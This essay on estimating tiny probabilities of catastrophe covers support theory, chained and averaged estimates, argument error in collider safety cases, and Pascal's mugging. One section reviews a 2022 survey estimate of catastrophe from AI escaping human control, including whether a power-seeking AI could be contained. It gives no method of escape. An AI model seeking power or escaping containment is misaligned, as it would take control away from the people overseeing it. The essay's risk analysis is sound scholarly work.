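The total can also depend on how finely someone divides the list. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some "support", s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The probability a person gives to a hypothesis H against an alternative A is s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

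Spelling out what a description includes usually brings more support to mind. Suppose "an accident in a physics experiment" has a support of 1 and "no accident" has a support of 99, so a person puts the accident at 1%. If naming five kinds of accident raises their combined support to 3, the person's answer becomes 3/102, or about 2.9%, although the event is the same. Spelling out the alternative makes the hypothesis seem less likely.

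In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together got 69%, and the average probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

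These doctors had to make their answers add up to 100%, but people who estimate scenarios one at a time don't have to. In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, but the averages add up to 164%. All four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

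Probability estimates tend to add up to more than 100% when there are more than two possibilities and people judge each one against an unspecified "everything else". When medical students in Toronto judged either the chance that this patient would survive his hospital stay or the chance that he would die, the average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So the doctors weren't simply overestimating whatever they were asked about. Naming more possibilities can also affect decisions. In a case of fever and headache, 32% of students wanted a brain scan if the description named five possible diagnoses, and 20% if it named only sinusitis.

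A list of disasters has the same structure as the Tel Aviv experiment, but with several hundred parts instead of four. The experiment can't show how large the excess would be on such a list, because all four medical outcomes were fairly likely and the doctors had experience with them.

Leaving things out causes the opposite problem. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that won't start. They asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 such cases and divide them among seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Other mechanics saw a tree with three of the branches missing. The cases from those branches belonged under "all other problems", but that branch grew only about half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics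 did much worse. A branch also seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two separate branches.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that knowing the subject reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Neither study shows how detailed a list should be. The mechanics' estimates were inconsistent, but without records of why cars fail to start, nobody can tell whether the full tree or the shorter one produced more accurate ones.

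Part of the explanation may be that people start from equal shares. Someone who knows nothing about K possibilities, of which exactly one must happen, might give each a probability of 1/K. In five studies published in 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's answers lean towards these equal shares, as if they began there and adjusted too little. The answers therefore depend on how the questioner divides the possibilities, an effect known as partition dependence. The effect was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that untrained participants also showed it when asked for a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

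Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, modelled a stated probability as a weighted average of the expert's real belief, an equal split across the possible answers, and the expert's answers to previous questions. Even a very small weight on the equal split would greatly inflate tiny probabilities. A question about whether one scenario will happen has two possible answers, so the equal split is 50% each, and a weight of 1% adds about half a percentage point. Over 300 separate questions, this alone adds 1.5 expected disasters. If a single question offered all 300 disasters plus "none of these", the equal split would be 1/301 each, and the same weight would add only about 0.01 expected disasters in total. Nobody has measured the weight for events this unlikely, but it would have to be extremely small to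 have little effect on the total.

### Fixing the total first

The obvious remedy is to first estimate the probability that at least one disaster of a certain kind will happen in a certain period, and then divide that probability among the scenarios. In the example above, asking a single yes-or-no question about all 300 disasters would add half a percentage point once instead of 300 times. The commenter who worked backwards from a total risk for a million physics experiments used this method.

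Suppose someone sets the total probability of catastrophe over a century at 0.1% and reserves half of it for disasters nobody has thought of. Dividing the other 0.05% among 300 named scenarios gives each an average probability of one in 600,000. Adding another scenario changes the shares but not the total. Anyone who assigns 1% to a single scenario has to justify a total at least ten times higher.

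A track record can sometimes put an upper limit on the total risk. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so by the 3/n rule the risk of extinction from all natural causes together is probably below one in 100,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century. This limit applies however many natural disasters are on the list. It is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if humans had died out. It also doesn't cover new activities, such as cooling a cubic metre of copper to 10 millikelvin.

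Some fields already routinely reserve some probability for the unknown. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, describes how police plan a search for a lost person. Each planner gives a probability to every hypothesis about where the person might be, including the "residual" hypothesis that they are outside the search area.

But someone who answers the general question without thinking about particular scenarios may forget most of them, as the mechanics did with the missing branches, and settle on a total that is too low, so it makes sense to estimate the total both ways. If the general question gives 0.1% and the separate entries add up to 40%, at least one of the answers is badly wrong, and the largest entries are the natural place to start checking. Redelmeier and colleagues also recommended comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For a disaster, that means describing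 the specific ways it could fail to happen as carefully as the way it could happen.

### Multiplying the steps in a chain

Many scenarios need several things to happen in turn. The chance that A, B and C all happen is the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, times the chance of C if both A and B happen. Each extra condition lowers the result or leaves it unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often break this rule. A detailed story can seem likelier than one of its parts because it fits better with what people expect. For example, a reactor accident caused by an earthquake may seem likelier than a reactor accident from any cause, although the first can't happen without the second.

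Breaking the story into steps and multiplying their probabilities prevents this mistake, but makes it easy to underestimate the total probability. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten steps at 50% each give about 0.1%. A sceptic who keeps adding conditions, each with a modest-sounding probability, can make almost anything look negligible. People also tend to forget that each probability should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A country that has built a weapon, hidden it and moved it to the border is much more likely to use it than it was at the start.

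Random errors distort a product less than a sum. If each of six steps is typically out by a factor of two in either direction, the product is typically out by a factor of between five and six. It would be out by a factor of 64 only if all six errors were in the same direction. Shared errors distort the product more because they compound. If all six estimates are 20% too low, the product is only about a quarter of what it should be.

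Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this problem with a conversation from 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard worried that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Enrico Fermi called it a remote possibility, and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that a 10% chance of dying isn't remote. Yudkowsky thought that nothing in the physics justified a number as low as 10%, and suspected that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he would have said 1% or one in 10,000. Fermi could easily have reached such a number by listing conditions that all had to be met: the reaction has to work, the army has to listen, and the physicists' own efforts have to make a difference.

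Fermi may have been more reasonable than this suggests. Several people who replied to Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had yet measured whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons, and that very few natural materials could have worked. One success also can't show that 10% was wrong, since about one in ten events with that probability should happen.

Yudkowsky objected more generally to listing the conditions for an outcome without listing the other ways to reach it. He raised this objection again over cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. One person had multiplied the probabilities of four conditions, which were at least 95%, 80%, 30% and 20%, and got a lower bound of about 5%. Yudkowsky replied that several of these steps had alternatives. If the company storing the bodies failed, another could take them over before they thawed,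 as had already happened once. If revival was very expensive, somebody might pay for it anyway.

If the last step has an alternative, independent route that also works 20% of the time, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and the probability of the whole chain rises from about 4.6% to 8.2%. If the third step also has a second route as good as its first, the total becomes 14%, about three times the original estimate, even though none of the original step probabilities has changed.

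Someone who lists only the alternatives makes the opposite mistake, and according to support theory each named route is likely to seem too probable. In arguments about unlikely disasters, the worried side often lists many routes to catastrophe and adds their probabilities, while the sceptical side takes one route, lists everything it needs and multiplies. Their estimates can differ by a factor of thousands even when both sides do the arithmetic correctly.

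### Averaging several estimates of one risk

If three people put the odds of a disaster at 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, there are two common ways to average them. The arithmetic mean adds the three probabilities and divides by three, which gives 3.4%, mostly because of the highest estimate. The geometric mean of the odds multiplies the three odds and takes the cube root, which gives 1 to 100, or about 1%. For small probabilities, this amounts to averaging the number of zeros.

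Which mean is better again depends on why the numbers differ. If the three people have the same evidence and their differences are noise around one true value, the errors pull the arithmetic mean upwards, and the geometric mean is a sensible default. If the three numbers are instead the risks in three equally likely situations, and nobody knows which is real, the chance of disaster is the arithmetic mean.

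In 2022 the health economist Froolow used the geometric mean to argue that the risk of catastrophe from AI escaping human control was about 1.6%, much lower than most of Froolow's survey respondents believed. The estimate used a chain of six steps adapted from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, including whether AI systems would be hard to align with human goals and whether one that sought power could be contained. Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

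About half of these random combinations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The results tend to be low because a single low answer makes the whole product low. For example, four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give about 1.3%. Later steps can't raise that figure, because even a certain step only multiplies it by 1.

The final figure depended heavily on the method of averaging.

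| How the 42 people's answers are combined | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply random combinations, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
| Multiply random combinations, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

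The second and third figures agree because, when a computer picks the answers for different steps independently, the average of the products is the product of the averages. Multiplying the averages would therefore have given the same figure without the 5,000 random combinations. The lowest figure was sensitive to a few extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when the most extreme tenth of the answers to each step was left out, as a reader had suggested.

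Froolow described the combinations as possible worlds, some with a low risk and some with a high one. Several critics objected that in that case only the arithmetic mean makes sense. Froolow's figures gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the total risk, and this contribution is more than 1.6%.

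A bet shows the same thing. Suppose an event has a probability of either 1% or 49%, depending on an unseen toss of a fair coin. A ticket gains $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. The event's overall probability is 25%, so the ticket gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, which would make the ticket appear to lose about $11 on average, so someone who relied on it would keep turning down a profitable bet.

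I think the critics are right about this. You could defend the geometric mean as a way of pooling noisy opinions about a single true risk, but most of the 5,000 combinations weren't anybody's opinion. Each mixed answers from up to six people, which breaks any link between one person's answers. Froolow conceded a reasonable argument for the arithmetic mean, and said that the choice of average mattered less than the spread of results.

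The method came from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to answer a different question. The blogger Scott Alexander explained their point with a coin toss that creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The expected number is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so an empty sky is no surprise. The expected number of civilisations can be huge even when the chance of seeing any is modest. For the risk of a catastrophe, however, the average probability across the possible worlds is the chance that it happens.

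The spread can still affect what to do. Froolow gave the example of a house in a neighbourhood where the average risk of an electrical fire is 10% a year. A builder then explains that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% risk and all the others have 1%, which implies that Smith wired about 18% of the houses. The owner's risk for the coming year is still 10%, but now it is worth finding out who did the wiring, because the owner should replace the wiring if Smith did it and can otherwise save the money. A year without a fire would also lower the chance that Smith wired the house to about 10%, and the risk for the next year to 6%.

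This works only because the two groups of houses really exist. You can describe a 10% risk as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or as an even chance of 1% or 19%, and the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer either description. Froolow's survey asked for single numbers, so someone who thought a step depended on a future fair coin toss would have answered 50%, and so would someone who thought the matter was already nearly settled but had no idea which way. Only the second person would have good reason to investigate, because the first would have nothing to find out yet.

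## How low the probability of a far-fetched claim can reasonably be

Suppose scientists study a planned experiment and report a one-in-a-billion chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Readers have good reason to think the chance is higher, because the scientists may have made a mistake. But if readers raise every tiny probability for this reason, the probabilities of enough different catastrophes will add up to an absurd total. Most far-fetched claims must therefore be very improbable, though it is hard to say how improbable a particular one is.

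### The chance that the argument is wrong

When scientists calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they assume that their argument is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for argument error, the chance that the argument is flawed.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, and these two cases exclude each other and leave nothing out. The probability of X is therefore the probability of "X and A" plus the probability of "X and not A". Each of these is the probability of the case multiplied by the probability of X in that case:

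P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The scientists' one in a billion is P(X | A), and they have said nothing about the other terms.

Suppose a reader finds the argument very solid and puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in 1,000. The reader also puts the chance of a catastrophe, if the argument is flawed, at one in 1,000. The first half of the formula then comes to just under one in a billion, and the second half to one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible doesn't remove the second half, since people also make mistakes in proofs.

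Allowing for a mistake in the scientists' argument will almost always raise their estimate of one in a billion. A mistake could have made the estimate too high, but by no more than one in a billion, and almost any probability that applies when the argument fails will be higher. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers a reported probability that is extremely close to 100%. A reported risk of 10% could move either way, and usually won't move far.

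Ord and colleagues also applied the correction to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the scientists' figure of one in a billion, the probability is 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. This is still a hundred times the scientists' figure.

### How often careful work contains mistakes

The chance of a flaw is the easier of the two missing numbers to estimate. A 2007 study of MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical papers, found that journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. It estimated that this would rise to between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if papers in all journals got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. But some retractions are for misconduct, and error rates may be lower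 in physics than in medicine. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw looks optimistic but not absurd for a long and original argument.

Ord and colleagues divided the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory is the general account of how things work, such as Newton's laws. The model applies the theory to one situation, for instance by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation gets a number out of the model. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose. Mistakes in arithmetic have nothing to do with whether the theory is right, so:

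P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

If these are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 1.2%, most of it from the model.

Calculations go wrong even when lives or a lot of money depend on them. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1–2% of the time. From this, Ord and colleagues guessed that risk analysts might make a mistake in about one simple calculation in 1,000.

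Models fail when they leave out something important. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, even though they understood the underlying physics and knew the stakes were high. Fallout from the explosion killed a Japanese fisherman.

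Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth shows how a theory can fail. Kelvin calculated how long the planet had been cooling and got 20 to 40 million years, but the real answer is about 4.5 billion. Nobody at the time knew that radioactive decay produces heat, and rechecking Kelvin's arithmetic would not have revealed it. This matters for far-fetched disasters because worries about them mostly involve physics or biology that nobody has discovered yet.

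### The collider safety arguments

The best-known test of argument error involves particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact and eventually consume the Earth. In 1999, physicists analyzed cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in space, and put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

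Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they reported. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody is alive to make observations on a planet that has been destroyed.

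Tegmark and Bostrom then repaired the argument, using evidence about when planets formed, and got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode is good evidence that respected physicists can miss a serious flaw in a safety argument. In this case the flaw turned out not to be hiding any danger, since the repaired estimate was lower than the original.

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, raised the fear of black holes, and its safety case changed several times. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes the sequence:

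| Year | Development |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Physicists say no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole |
| 2001 | Two teams show that the new collider could, under certain assumptions |
| 2003 | A CERN group says any black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation |
| 2004 | A pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questions whether Hawking radiation exists |
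| 2008 | Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano publish an argument meant to hold even without it |

The verdict was "safe" each time, but the reasons changed. Johnson thought this could be a sign that the physicists were working towards an answer they had already chosen. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the reviews, later called them a "foregone conclusion", but his reason was that the cosmic ray argument seemed to answer every new worry.

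Ord and colleagues asked how confident someone would need to be to approve the collider. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, which they thought generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. If society would accept only one expected death, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 1.5 in a million. They thought it too bold to assume even that the chance is below 0.15% without a substantial argument.

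This is the weakest step in their case, because they gave no argument for a higher figure either. The whole result depends on a number they admitted nobody really knows. Johnson suggested borrowing error rates from other research, such as one in 100 for biomedical papers that deserve retraction. He would treat these rates as the main part of the upper limit on the collider's risk. But the risk would reach that limit only if a flawed argument made disaster certain, and Johnson accepted that a flaw wouldn't mean the collider was dangerous.

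Very small probabilities cited as evidence of safety deserve the same care. In a talk at Oxford, Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that one particular white dwarf would have survived until now if the laws of physics allowed the collider to make dangerous black holes. This figure assumes that the physicists have correctly modelled how such a black hole would behave inside a star, and nobody can be sure enough of a model to justify a probability that low.

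### How independent arguments help

A second argument for safety helps if it can still work when the first fails. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails given that the first has.

Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments of this kind. First, several different theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate quickly. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped some of them long ago without harm. Third, even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter during the Earth's lifetime, or so quickly that they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

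If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, all three will be flawed one time in a million. But if the same assumption or wishful thinking affects them all, so that a flaw in one raises the chance of a flaw in each of the next to 30%, all three will be flawed about one time in 1,100.

In 2007 one of the collider's magnets broke apart during a test because the designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the mistake. If each review had an independent 10% chance of missing it, all four would do so only once in 10,000 cases, so it is more likely that the reviewers shared a blind spot. The group that CERN set up in 2007 to reassess the collider's safety could have had the same problem, since all five members came from CERN's own theory division. Ord and colleagues recommended having one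 team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real.

The years of running since then without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety, because in one version of the scenario, with a single extra dimension of space, a black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

### Applying the correction to a long list

A correction of one in a million seems harmless for a single experiment, but it adds up when applied to many claims. Suppose someone has a list of 10,000 unrelated claims, each with an argument that its danger is only one in a billion, and makes the same correction to all of them. This adds about 1% to the total probability of disaster. With a million claims, the expected number of disasters is about one. Both results come from the correction, which has nothing to do with the content of any claim.

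The table keeps the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000 and changes only the chance of disaster given a flaw.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Corrected probability of each claim | Expected disasters among 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

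The total varies by a factor of 100,000 across the rows, although the scientists' error rate is the same in each. No single figure, such as one in 1,000, can therefore serve as a standard allowance for what happens when an argument fails, and each figure used needs its own justification.

Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets and exactly one will win. The argument that a given ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance assumes a fair draw, and there is perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance that the draw is rigged. If we gave every ticket a one-in-1,000 chance of winning when the draw is rigged, the tickets' overall probabilities would add up to about 11 winners. But a rigged draw still has only one winner, and the holder of an ordinary ticket has no reason to think it was rigged in their favour. The ticket's chance therefore stays at one in ten million whether or not the argument is sound.

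We can also treat the scientists' argument as evidence and work in odds. Suppose competent scientists would produce a convincing argument for safety one time in 1,000 if the danger were real, and nearly always if it were not. Reading such an argument should then divide the odds of danger by only about 1,000, even if the scientists' own figure is one in a trillion. Someone who started at one in 1,000 would end at about one in a million, as in the original example, while someone who started at one in a billion would end at about one in a trillion.

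The chance that an argument is wrong limits how far the argument can reduce a probability, but it doesn't set a minimum for that probability. How low the probability can be also depends on how likely the danger seemed before anyone argued that it was safe. For black holes at CERN, that prior probability can't be negligible, because physicists had published theories in which the collider would produce them. Nobody has a theory in which a very cold lump of copper destroys the world, so the prior probability of that can be far lower.

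### Why most detailed claims must be very improbable

The probabilities of rival claims can't add up to more than 100%, so the limit on their average probability falls quickly as the claims get more detailed. Suppose a story about cold copper has 20 details, each with two possibilities. There are 1,048,576 versions of the story, at most one of which is true, so their average probability can't be higher than about one in a million. With 100 details, the average is below one in 10³⁰.

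This limits only the average probability of the versions. Evidence can make one version far more likely than the rest, as when a detective solves a case. The limit also doesn't apply to a vague claim that covers many of the versions, such as "something about very cold matter destroys the world". Anyone judging whether an experiment is safe should assess that vague claim. The limit is more relevant to a single vivid story, because many other stories could have been told instead.

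Complexity-based priors make this a general rule. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Pascal's Muggle* that each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A hypothesis that takes k bits gets a prior of about 2⁻ᵏ. The number of possible descriptions doubles with each bit, so the probability of each one must fall at least this fast on average to keep the total within 100%.

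A hypothesis's length is measured by a complete description that a computer could run, not by a sentence in English. "Thor makes the lightning" is a short sentence, but a program that simulates Thor would have to include a whole mind, which takes much more space than the equations of electromagnetism. For the same reason, "a magician controls the world" is a much more complicated hypothesis than it sounds.

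Someone who assigns a claim a tiny prior of this kind can still come to believe it. Before a coin is tossed 20 times, any particular sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about one in a million, yet anyone who watches the tosses will be nearly certain which sequence came up. Each toss in the sequence halves its prior probability, and seeing that toss supplies about one bit of evidence, which is enough to offset the halving.

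Nobody can use the rule to work out whether the cold copper scenario deserves a probability of one in a billion or one in 10³⁰, because no general method can find the shortest description of a hypothesis, and the length depends partly on the programming language. The rule does give a reason to start with a low probability and ask what evidence justifies raising it.

### The leverage penalty

Lowering a claim's probability for its complexity doesn't by itself defeat Pascal's mugging. A being with the power to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰) might take more than 332 bits to describe. If each bit halves the probability, the expected gain is then less than one life. But if the stranger offers a googolplex lives (1 followed by a googol zeros), the description would have to be about a googol bits long to keep the expected gain that low, and a few words are enough to define a googolplex.

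The economist Robin Hanson proposed a second reduction, which Yudkowsky called a leverage penalty, based on how few people can have power over many others. Suppose there are N people, and each person's fate is decided by one decision-maker. At most N/X decision-makers can each control the fates of X people, so a person picked at random has at most a one-in-X chance of having that much power. Yudkowsky allowed for up to ten people sharing responsibility for an outcome, and for up to ten such outcomes in each person's life, which raises the limit to 100/X.

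Before considering any evidence, the expected number of lives that depend on a random person is then at most X × 100/X, or 100. The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, because the probability falls as fast as the number rises.

Hanson's argument has the advantage of starting from the fact that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of very many. Starting from the wish to keep five dollars would be suspicious, because it would mean choosing a belief for the comfortable decision it leads to.

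For ordinary catastrophes, though, the leverage penalty is easy to overcome. In a disaster that kills 7 billion people, the limit for a random person is about one in 70 million. But very few people run experiments that go beyond anything in nature. If one person in a million does, and everyone who could destroy the world in this way is among them, the limit for one of these experimenters is about 1.4%. CUORE's physicists can therefore take hardly any reassurance from the penalty and have to rely on what they know about copper.

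Yudkowsky made a similar calculation for the whole future. Suppose the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life. The prior probability of being one of those humans is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, and anyone who looks around a room and sees that they live on Earth before all those centuries has far more than that. But if simulations of early humans are common, what they see is weaker evidence that they have any influence.

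### Probabilities too small for evidence to change

The leverage penalty also prevents a person from ever seeing enough evidence to believe that a googolplex lives are at stake. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger responds to a refusal by opening a fiery hole in the sky, which everyone in the street can see, but the listener still refuses to believe the claim. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take more than a googol bits of evidence, and a century of eyesight at a million bits a second supplies only about 3 × 10¹⁵. However impressive the display, a malfunction in the listener's brain will always be more likely than the mugger's claim.

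Yudkowsky then imagined a physicist who finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. They also imply that future people could use dark energy to support a googolplex lives. A colleague who applies the leverage penalty has to reject the equations, because they would give people alive today too much influence. This is a serious objection, because nobody should dismiss well-tested physics over how many descendants it would allow humanity to have.

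A partial reply is that the listener can still think the mugger is almost certainly lying, but pay anyway. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the probability that the mugger is honest rises from one in X to a billion in X, and the expected number of lives saved rises to a billion. The listener's decision then depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names. Yudkowsky still found it odd to hand over the money while believing so firmly that it would do no good.

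Yudkowsky preferred to abandon the prior if something like this really happened. A person who has given a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and then sees evidence of ten billion to one in its favour, should suspect that the original number was wrong or that the evidence is weaker than it looks, rather than simply update to 10⁻⁹⁰. People can't work out everything their beliefs imply, so they sometimes have to correct a prior as well as update it. But the evidence has to be real, so the mugger can't win the argument by asking the listener to imagine it and then demanding to know what the prior must have been.

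The mugger also tries a version of the argument for the 1% minimum, asking whether any fallible person could make 3^^^3 statements and be wrong only once. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could, but rejected the minimum because of the same 100% limit. He argued that there must be some reason to consider a claim before anyone needs to worry about being overconfident in rejecting it. He didn't say exactly what makes a claim worth considering, and described the problem as wide open.

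This reply works against setting a minimum probability for every claim, but it doesn't protect the leverage penalty from argument error. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the penalty is correct and 1% confident that priors should depend on complexity alone. They can take a weighted average of the two sets of priors, and since each set adds up to at most 1, so does the average. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe, its complexity-based prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so its averaged prior is at least 10⁻³⁰³. A little over 1,000 bits of evidence would now be enough to change the person's mind. However, 10⁻³⁰³ times a googolplex is still an unimaginable number of lives, so expected value again favors paying the mugger.

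Anyone who maximises expected value must therefore either use priors so low that no evidence could convince them of truly enormous stakes, or stay open to evidence and let a large enough number determine what they do. The first option ensures that no mugger can ever exploit them. Changing the probabilities doesn't seem to avoid both problems, which is one reason some philosophers would change the decision rule.

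### Chappell and Thorstad on 1% credences

In late 2025 two philosophers argued about how this applies to the long-term future. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) started from Ord and colleagues' point about argument error. He concluded that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, and so that showing the stakes are probably low does not show that the expected stakes are low.

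One critic, David Thorstad, wrote about the "time of perils" hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the risk of human extinction is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk instead stays at 10% per century, humanity can expect to last only about ten more centuries, so preventing extinction today gains fairly little. If the risk soon falls to one in a million per century, humanity can expect to last about a million centuries. Thorstad argued that the hypothesis was probably false, and that a high risk today might therefore weaken the case for giving overwhelming priority to preventing extinction.

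Chappell's arithmetic is right. Someone who gives the hypothesis a probability of 1%, and gives the other 99% to a constant risk of 10% per century, should expect about 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 10 centuries, or roughly 10,000. The hypothesis accounts for 99.9% of that total. With these figures, it stops mattering much only when its probability is well below one in 100,000. Chappell later used the term "best model fallacy" for calculating expected value from the likeliest model alone.

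Thorstad replied in December on the blog Reflective Altruism, in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), and called this way of arguing the "nontrivial probability gambit". Thorstad objected that people were giving implausible claims a probability like 1% without offering much new evidence, then relying on the huge stakes to complete the argument.

Thorstad's first reason was that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, which the post calls the naming game. Perhaps everyone will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, or a dictator named Carol will torture all living beings for a very long time. Nobody should give such a story a probability of 1%, and Thorstad would give the carols less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Inventing a happy story to offset each unhappy one doesn't help, so people have to argue about which stories are more plausible. As with the stories about cold copper, people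 can invent far more than 100 incompatible futures, and these can't all have a probability of 1%.

The second reason was that the time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims. In the versions that make the future most valuable, the risk of extinction is now around 10–20% per century, falls by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stays that low for a million or even a billion years without exception. Thorstad saw no obvious reason to give this combination a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

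Thorstad also warned that each use of the gambit lowers the probability of the conclusion. Someone might give 1% to the time of perils, then 1% to a huge future population, then 1% to a moral theory on which that population matters enormously. If the conclusion needs all three, they multiply to one in a million, and a dozen such steps make 10⁻²⁴. How much this matters depends on the number of people the argument starts with. Thorstad quoted the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who used a figure of 10⁵² future people, which a dozen steps at 1% would reduce only to 10²⁸. Repeated discounts can defeat an argument that starts with a smaller number, but they can't defeat every argument that starts with 10⁵² unless some of the steps are much less likely than 1%.

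Chappell answered in the comments under Thorstad's post that the 1% was only an illustration. His original post was about how expected value works and wasn't meant to persuade anyone who thought the time of perils hypothesis had a negligible probability. He had also made an exception for cases where high stakes on opposite sides cancel out. He objected that Thorstad's paper called the hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive", when the question was whether its probability was negligible. Thorstad replied that academic readers already know that unlikely outcomes can matter, and that he had let them choose their own probabilities because the paper didn't contain enough evidence to support a particular number.

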